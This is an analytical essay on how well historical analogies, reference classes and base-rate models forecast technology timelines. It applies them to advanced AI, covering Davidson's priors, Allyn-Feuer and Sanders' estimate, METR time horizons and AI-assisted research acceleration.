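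The slowest steps in technological change may depend on one generation replacing another. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined fields of biology and medicine in which a leading scientist had died early. Afterwards, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. Some ideas apparently took hold only after the leading scientist was gone. Some habits in offices and hospitals probably also change only when staff retire, and faster research won't make that happen sooner.

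A forecaster who expects research to speed up should shorten only the part of a past wait that was spent on work that can go faster. British gas turbines took 46 years from invention to the UKERC review's threshold for widespread use, and European rules restricted the burning of gas in power stations for 15 of those years. Even if everything in the other 31 years had been work that could go ten times faster, which is a generous assumption, the total would have been about 18 years. Dividing the whole wait by ten gives less than five. The same calculation applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, but for most inventions nobody has worked out how many of the years went to work that could be sped up and how many to delays that could not.

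## How well analogies and long-range forecasts have predicted

Separating work from delay makes a forecast more careful, but the only way to learn whether careful forecasts come true is to score past ones. A few researchers have scored whole collections of forecasts, because famous misses such as Wright's and Rutherford's can't show how often forecasts are right. The accuracy they report ranges from 3% to 76%. Some forecasters are better than others, but much of that range comes from how the scorers decided what counted as a forecast and what counted as correct.

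### Experiments with structured analogies

The best-known experiment on forecasting by analogy was about conflicts rather than technology. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and the occupation of a museum by Dutch artists who wanted government support. The experts read a disguised description of each conflict and chose from a short list of possible decisions.

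Some experts relied on their own judgement. Others listed past conflicts that resembled the one described, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible decisions matched its outcome. The researchers used the outcome of each expert's closest match as the forecast. If an expert expected the nurses to win but rated a failed strike as the closest case, the forecast was that they would lose.

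Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing and 46% for experts who used the procedure. Green and Armstrong report 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaborating with other people didn't help. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which undergraduates scored 29%, so expertise alone improved accuracy very little. That study used only 106 expert forecasts, so the experts' four-point lead over guessing could easily be luck.

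The 60% figure is less reliable than it looks because relevant experience wasn't randomly assigned among the experts. Those who had lived through a similar conflict may have understood the new one better whatever method they used. The rise from 32% to 46% is better evidence for the procedure because it doesn't depend on picking out the best-placed experts afterwards.

It is doubtful that much of this gain would carry over to forecasting when inventions will arrive. The experts had only a few decisions to choose from, so even a rough analogy could help them pick the right one, whereas an invention could arrive in any year or never. Strikes and takeovers are also common and usually end within months, so a negotiator may have seen dozens of them from start to finish. The people in a pay dispute have familiar motives, so one dispute is informative about the next. But the cause of one invention's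 delay, such as the lack of a suitable engine for the aeroplane, may not apply to another.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) tested structured analogies for forecasting the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics. The method improved accuracy by an average of 5.1% over unaided judgement. The two studies measure accuracy differently, but the smaller gain may mean that analogies help less when forecasters aren't choosing from a short list of answers.

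The procedure still seems worth copying. People who forecast technologies often cite a single earlier invention, and they can easily pick one that supports a date they already had in mind. Having to list several inventions and rate them before working out what they imply makes this harder.

### Martino's checklist and the railway analogy

Green and Armstrong let their experts decide what made two cases similar, whereas Joseph Martino, a former US Air Force officer, gave forecasters a checklist in *Technological forecasting for decision making* (1983). They were to compare two technologies on nine dimensions: technological, economic, managerial, political, social, cultural, intellectual, religious and ethical, and ecological. The managerial dimension, for example, covers whether anyone knows how to run a project of the necessary size.

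The supersonic airliner is an example of a case where the checklist can be used to find important differences. Jet airliners began crossing the Atlantic in 1958 and took over long-distance flying within about a decade. In 1965, a forecaster who compared supersonic airliners with these jets on technology alone might have expected a similar takeover by about 1980. Concorde flew in 1969, so the engineering was ready in time. But Concorde had an economic disadvantage, because it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Congress stopped paying for an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

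A forecaster in 1965 could have predicted some of this, but not the rise in oil prices. And the checklist doesn't include a way to convert differences into years, so it is better for identifying a bad analogy than for predicting a date. Martino also warned that people know how earlier cases turned out and may try to repeat a success or avoid a failure, so the first technology can change how the second develops.

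NASA sponsored a much longer comparison, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish. Its contributors studied particular episodes in American railway history and tried to use the railway's impact in each area to infer what impact spaceflight might have, according to *The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited* (Launius, 2014).

One contributor, the economic historian Robert Fogel, had recently estimated that American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower without railways, because canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight. He thought that no single innovation had been indispensable to growth, and that spaceflight was unlikely to be an exception. If he was right, the argument that spaceflight would transform the economy as the railway had was based on a false premise.

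Mazlish thought historians had to study the economic, political and cultural effects of a technology like the railway together, because each influenced the others. The effects also changed as the railway developed and differed between countries. He considered the analogy useful for raising questions about spaceflight but a poor way to predict the answers.

The growth of the railways would have been a poor guide to the pace of human spaceflight. Fifty years after regular passenger services began in the United States in 1830, the country had over 90,000 miles of track. More than sixty years after the first human spaceflight in 1961, fewer than a thousand people have reached orbit. Launius returned to the comparison to ask how governments can encourage private companies to invest in space. The railway is more useful for that question, because historians can trace the effects of land grants and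 subsidies.

### Scores for long-range technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright attributes the higher share to falling costs, which let more people experiment with computers and improve them, and so kept costs falling.

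Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observed that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. Nobody lives in an undersea colony, and although automated grocery stores were technically feasible, people didn't want them.

Albright sensibly advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technology, but those trends are easier to identify in hindsight. In 1967 the speed of passenger transport had been rising for over a century, so that trend looked at least as dependable as the falling cost of computing.

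Military forecasts have apparently done much better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used experts' ratings to assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems and electronic warfare. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. Here too, the kind of technology mattered. Kott reports a large difference in accuracy between forecasts about gathering and processing information and the rest.

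The high score may be partly due to how slowly armies buy equipment. In War on the Rocks, Kott writes that a major programme commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first use, after ten or more years of work on the science. Much of the equipment of 2020 was therefore already in development in the 1990s, and people who followed defence research could have known about it. Predicting that such work will succeed is useful to a military planner, but it is much easier than predicting when a device will arrive if nobody yet knows how it would work.

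Accuracy was lower in an older and broader sample. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the sampled predictions by Americans had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Fye (2013) is the most useful of these studies for someone who wants to know when a technology will arrive. Of nine forecast attributes, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

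That last result contradicts a common impression, also expressed in the forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists judge well what is possible but are often too optimistic about when it will happen. Fye's result deserves more weight because the post relies on its author's reading rather than on a scored sample. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of forecasts and also found errors in both directions. Factories adopted the integration technologies of the 1980s less than forecasters had expected, and the internet far more.

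### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Two writers have reviewed futurists' track records and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, found the record about as good as one would expect from thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard. The programmer Dan Luu found that every futurist he reviewed had a poor record.

Karnofsky worked with the firm Arb Research, which scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, so their fame doesn't depend on having been right. Arb took predictions only from their non-fiction, searching 475 files, about a third of the total, and rated each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would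 have landed on Mars. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky leaves the ambiguous ones out of his accuracy rates. The annual State of AI Report gives two rates for its own predictions, one counting partial hits as misses and one giving them half credit. The last two columns apply those rules to Arb's scores.

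| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Accuracy without ambiguous cases | With half credit | Counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 45% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 34% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky because many of Asimov's correct predictions were not obvious at the time. Arb rated the difficulty of predictions from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base a prediction on). Of Heinlein's predictions rated 4 or 5, one was right and 16 were wrong.

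The sample is much weaker evidence about timing than its size suggests, because most of the predictions had no clear date. For these, Arb usually assumed the average for the same writer. They can show whether the writer foresaw a technology, but provide little evidence of whether he knew when it would come. Only 25 predictions from all three writers were difficult, about technology and definitely dated. Of these, 11 were right, seven wrong and seven ambiguous.

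Scorers also disagree about individual predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore an Asimov article using Arb's rules. Its scores agreed with Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, even though Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer together.

Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and scored their predictions exactly as written. He counted a near miss as a miss, and he ignored statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could refute them. Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends, was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The other futurists' predictions were mostly too vague to score or were about dates still far in the future.

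Kurzweil counts 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, which gives him a success rate of 86%. Luu checked the list that one article had cited in support of the 86% and found that four of the 59 predictions he could rate were right. For example, he marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting that machines in the early 2000s would transcribe speech well enough for deaf people to follow it. Transcription machines existed by 2010, but Luu considers them very poor.

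The two writers also disagree about a survey in which Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false. Karnofsky reports that 52% were false, and that false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects that these figures come from adding up all the votes, although many volunteers had skipped questions. He averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and only three averages rounded to "true".

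*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, combines the same ratings in several ways. Three predictions count as true if the test is an average below 1.5, six if it is a median of 1, eight if it is an average below 2, and 14 if it is a most common rating of 1. The share of true predictions therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, with no credit for "weakly true". For example, raters most often gave a 1 to a prediction about cochlear implants, but its average was about 2.5 because they seem to have disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

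The scoring rule can change a forecaster's score a lot, even when one person does all the scoring. Luu gave Steve Yegge, a programmer who mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written, but 7 or 8 with credit for getting the general direction right. Easy predictions also raise a score. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims.

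But no scoring rule in the table explains the whole gap between Asimov's 44% and Kurzweil's 7%. The rest comes partly from scoring different people and partly from asking different questions. Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction to trust, so he tested whether specific statements were true. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people who think about the distant future can say anything useful about it, and a prediction that comes true five years late may still be useful.

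They disagree similarly about Kahn and Wiener's list. Luke Muehlhauser, in a review published by Coefficient Giving, took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95% and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks being right about 45% of the time on interesting questions is a reasonable result. Both can be right, because a forecaster can have useful ideas about the future and still be far too sure of them.

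For dates, Luu's strictness is closer to what a forecaster needs, since a ten-year error may be what the forecaster wants to avoid. But a hit rate is still a crude measure, because under a strict rule someone whose predictions all come true one year late scores zero, the same as someone whose predictions are all fifty years late. Measuring the error in years would distinguish them.

### Reference classes and the choice between them

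Anyone using these track records has to decide whose applies. Someone who writes about the technology of 2060 may resemble Asimov, Kaku or a military planner, whose hit rates differ widely. Forecasters face the same difficulty whenever they use past cases to predict a new one.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo illustrate the method in "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts" (1993) with the example of a school curriculum that Kahneman helped write in Israel. Everyone on the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

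The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed this into *reference class forecasting*. A planner chooses a set of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and uses it to adjust the estimate for the new project. In Flyvbjerg's data on 258 transport projects, railways cost an average of 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Under British government guidance from 2004, which drew on this work, a planner who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 57% to the estimate for a railway and 32% for a road.

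A railway tunnel belongs to two of these classes, and their averages differ by 11 percentage points. This is an example of the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes with different averages, and the data don't show which one to use. The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works fairly well for railways, because people have built so many, but a narrow class of technologies often contains one case or none.

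Suppose a forecaster in 2015 wanted to predict when driverless taxis would reach the average country. The first working version existed, since Google had just sent a passenger through ordinary traffic in a car with nobody at the wheel. A driverless taxi is a road vehicle, and adoption studies by Comin and Mestieri and by Fink and colleagues found that cars took an average of 36 years to reach a country and electric cars took 37. Counting from 2015, that gives 2051 or 2052. But the difficult part of a driverless taxi is its computer, and mobile phones and personal computers took an average of 14 years, which gives 2029.

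Both classes are defensible, and their dates are more than twenty years apart. Self-driving road vehicles would be a closer match than either, but no wait in that class had ended. The two dates average to about 2040, but that figure depends on weighting the classes equally, which also needs a justification. Tom Davidson, who has used several reference classes to forecast advanced AI, gives each one an explicit weight, so readers who disagree can substitute their own.

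### Causes, counterexamples and ranges

A forecaster can choose between the classes more sensibly by asking why the earlier technologies were slow. Cars needed better roads and a supply of fuel, and electric cars needed better batteries. Driverless taxis can use existing roads, and passengers can book them on phones they already own, so some of the car's delays won't recur. But a taxi costs far more than a phone, and its operator may need permission from regulators in each new city. A forecaster who applies the car's 36 years should be able to say which of its delays will also affect driverless taxis.

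The next step is to look for cases where the same cause had a different result. If licensing rules are supposed to slow the spread of driverless taxis, ride-hailing apps are a counterexample, because they spread to dozens of countries within a few years despite rules that protected ordinary taxis. Automatic lifts, by contrast, spread slowly. Manufacturers were selling them early in the twentieth century, but many large buildings still employed lift operators in the 1950s. A forecaster who knows both cases should be less confident that regulation will determine how fast driverless taxis spread, and may also consider how long passengers take to trust a machine.

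The forecast should then be a range, based on the spread of individual cases. The gap between 2029 and 2052 is too narrow because both dates are averages. In Comin and Mestieri's samples, 90% of countries had mobile phones within 19 years and cars within 65. At those rates, nine in ten countries would have driverless taxis by 2034 if they spread like phones, but only by 2080 if they spread like cars. For a technology that nobody has built, the forecast should also include some probability that it will never arrive, just as 40% of the curriculum teams never finished.

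A range this wide can still help someone make a decision. The US National Academies consider a forecast successful if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it. Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* gives the example of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners wrote several accounts of the future instead of one prediction. The company then diversified its sources of oil before the embargo of 1973–74, without needing to know when an embargo would come. This is a favourite success story among futurists, though, and they are less likely to mention companies that paid to prepare for shortages that never came.

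## What the historical record implies for advanced AI

A forecaster can estimate the odds of advanced AI while knowing almost nothing about how it works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a field of research. This person has since heard only how much effort researchers are making and that they have not yet succeeded. Success meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He used the history of other research efforts to work out what odds of AGI this person should give.

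### Odds from a record of failure

Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace had devised a rule for estimating the odds in such cases. Applied to AI in 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

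Davidson kept the method but chose a much lower *first-trial probability*, the chance of success that a forecaster gives the first year of effort, before seeing any failures. If this is 1/*N*, there is an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year has fallen to 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of success within *m* more years is

1 − (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

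The fraction is the chance of failing every time. The chance of failing next year is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), and the chance for the year after that is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1). Multiplying all these terms cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. Here are three examples for the ten years from 2026.

| *N* | Research counted from | Failed years (*n*) | Chance of AGI within ten years |
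|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1956 | 70 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1956 | 70 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 2012 | 14 | 8.1% |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not Davidson's forecasts. The last row starts in 2012, when neural networks became the dominant method for labelling images, and ignores the 56 years of failure before that. Even this later start raises the chance less than a more hopeful choice of *N* does.

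Seventy years of failure to build AGI are weaker evidence against its arriving soon than they sound. If the yearly chance of success started at 1 in 300, they lower it only to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

So the result depends almost entirely on *N*, which Davidson chose using four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list omits fields that failed, he gave a conservative first-trial probability of 1/300 as well as an optimistic one of 1/50. The conservative probability implies a 25% chance of success within a century.

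The second class was a check on the method. If scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, and Davidson expected fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, the first-trial probability for each should be below about 1/100. The third was the history of transformative change. He assumed there had been two transformative events and allowed for faster progress in recent times, which gave an upper limit of 1/130. The last was famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have resolved about one in 170 each year. This class had the best data, but he thought it was the least relevant to AI.

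Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research now contains far more work than a year in the 1950s did, so Davidson also counted trials in units other than years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He assumed that a normal field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research since 1930. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, which gives AI roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a normal field.

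In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. On Davidson's assumptions, this computation grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 held the record. If the price of computation fell a hundredfold by 2036 and someone then spent $100 billion on a single training run, it would grow by another six factors of ten. Those 16 years would then contain over a third as many trials as the previous 64.

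The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The computation figure is highest partly because Davidson gave half the weight in that row to versions that start counting from a recent date. He also averaged the $100 billion assumption with a cautious one, in which the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million. The second assumption proved far too cautious, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

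Davidson combined the three versions by giving each a weight of 30% and keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition and published a tool so that readers could enter their own.

### What these odds leave out

Davidson's recluse never learns what AI systems can do. In 2020, with *N* at 300, the formula gave a 2.7% chance of AGI within ten years, and today it gives 2.6%. The estimate has fallen slightly despite advances such as ChatGPT, because the only new information the formula uses is that AGI has not arrived.

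Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress so that readers could add it afterwards, and he listed the omission as a weakness. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made the odds of AGI in the next few years too high, since the best systems were obviously far from AGI. By the same reasoning, the odds could now be too low.

A more technical objection is that a research field has no clear first trial and no obvious probability to assign to one. Davidson chose *N* so that the odds over several decades look reasonable, which gives almost the same result whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The formula also implies that AGI was more likely in 1956 than in any later year. To see how much this mattered, he tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower odds for the early decades, but after about fifty years the two models agreed within a factor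 of two. They agree because neither includes any information about how many steps remain. Someone who thinks many steps clearly remain should give lower odds than either model.

### Whether the old causes of delay apply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that must happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these to get a 0.4% chance of all ten. Both still thought AGI would probably come eventually, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

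"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" bases much of its case on precedent. It assumes that computer hardware will follow its long-run trend and that a severe depression occurs once every 200 years, and it notes that robots still fail at basic tasks after decades of work. Seven of its ten steps to transformative AGI match a cause that delayed earlier technologies.

| Cause of delay | Earlier example | Chance of getting past it by 2043 |
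|---|---|---|
| Missing components | The aeroplane's engine | Algorithms for AGI, 60%; a way for AI to learn faster than people, 40% |
| Cost | Babbage's calculating machine | Running costs below $25 an hour, 16% |
| Physical plant | ITER, the fusion reactor | Cheap, capable robots, 60%; enough chips and power, 46% |
| Reorganisation | Factories built around a steam engine | No estimate |
| Regulation and deliberate restraint | European limits on gas in power stations | No serious delay from regulation, 70%; none prompted by AI itself, 90% |

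The other three steps are avoiding serious delay from war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. If nothing outside the industry caused delays, their answer would still be about 1%. A reader who is certain about algorithms, learning and cost would get about 10%. But that reader should probably raise the later figures too, because a cheap machine that can do any mental work would help engineers design robots and chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, though their 46% for chips and power suggests they didn't expect the help to be decisive.

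They were also forecasting something harder to achieve than Davidson's AGI, since their version includes physical work and must already be in use on a large scale. Their 0.4% therefore reflects much of the adoption lag as well as the time needed to build a first working version.

### Missing components

George Cayley knew that his aeroplane lacked a light engine. AI researchers are less sure what AI lacks, so they mostly look for tasks at which it still fails. METR, a nonprofit, measures progress with a *time horizon*. It records how long people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Until recently the horizon was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

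A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, but beyond thirty minutes the difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extend the trend from its early years may be based on progress that was easier to make.

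Most of METR's tasks also had a clear right answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

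A lack of judgement could hold back AI. Developers have made models good at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check each answer immediately, but not when it takes a year to learn whether a research direction was good. Skill at quickly checkable work may carry over to other work, or developers may need an idea that nobody has had yet. If they need a new idea, the time horizon would be of little use for predicting when it will come.

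Success rates on real work are a useful check on any test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

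The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than the METR plot implies. He adds that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predict.

Naam seems to be right about the level. Agents completed just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their horizon for real work was probably between two and three hours. The trend is less clear. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about ten points, and between those months the rates rose by more than twenty points. That is roughly the rise one would expect if agents could handle tasks four times as long with the same success. Doubling every four months would have multiplied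 the length by about 3.4 over the same period. These are rough figures for one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But Naam could be right about the 80% level too, if agents improved quickly on long tasks that they usually fail and slowly on short ones that they nearly always complete.

### Cost and physical plant

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the cost step the least likely of the ten. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that computer hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years.

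The first of those numbers is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, gave a median estimate of 10^15 operations a second for matching the brain's performance, which is at least 100,000 times lower. If Carlsmith is right, the gap in efficiency disappears. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised that AI might need much more or much less computation than their figure for the brain, and their 16% is an average over that range.

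Current company spending doesn't settle the matter either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. That is twelve times the $25 threshold, but one researcher may be running many agents at once, and list prices aren't OpenAI's costs. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Nobody found Babbage's machine worth its price in that way. Cost already seems to be a minor obstacle for research and programming, but it could still delay the use of AI in cheaper work.

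Office workers can use AI on the computers they have, so it mostly avoids the delay that old buildings caused for electric motors. Developers still need chips, data centres and power stations, which take years to build. METR looked for such obstacles at the AI company Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. But METR said that its understanding of the subject had changed several times during the work and that it had no confidence in the conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The conclusion also covers only one of the seventeen years between 2026 and 2043.

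Robotics matters only to some forecasts of advanced AI. A machine that can't move a box could meet Davidson's definition, but not Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

### Reorganisation

People have taken up AI much faster than organisations have. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using it every week. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. The bureau later broadened the question and has reported higher figures since, which aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

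These two measures have different thresholds. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as a user, while a firm counts only if it uses AI in its work. If wide use means half the population, neither measure had reached it in 2025. ChatGPT's 800 million users were about a tenth of humanity, but it reached that share in under three years, much faster than the telephone or the car did.

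Paul David's history of the electric motor suggests we should expect this contrast. Anyone can try a new tool, but a firm benefits fully only after it has changed who does what. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same prediction for hospitals and other safety-critical organisations. Firms don't have to replace their buildings this time, so reorganisation may take less than the four decades that factories needed, though how much less is a guess.

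Sales suggest faster adoption than the survey does. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was on pace to grow eightfold in a year.

Much of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can keep growing at anything like that rate once it accounts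 for most of the total.

### Regulation

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to act once computers could think and talk and were getting cheaper. They gave a 30% chance that regulation would stop transformative AGI from arriving by 2043. So far, governments have done little to slow development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that US rules for independent auditing of AI are still taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and debates in Congress.

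In September 2026, after AI agents had carried out several serious hacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Any company can leave a voluntary agreement, so it is weaker than the European rules that kept gas out of power stations for 15 years.

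Regulation would probably delay the use of AI more than its development. A licensing rule for medical software keeps a program out of hospitals but doesn't stop a laboratory from improving it. Only limits on training or chips would delay the first AGI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Few past technologies have helped to develop their own successors. Machinists have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers design computer chips on computers, but in both cases people have done most of the thinking. If AI took over that thinking too, the time between past advances would be a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

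The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data and staff. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

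METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. If a pace of 1.9 means 0.9 of extra speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of that, and Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 without AI. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

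This finding warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would help other developers go faster. That may be true, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusion, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to examine the evidence.

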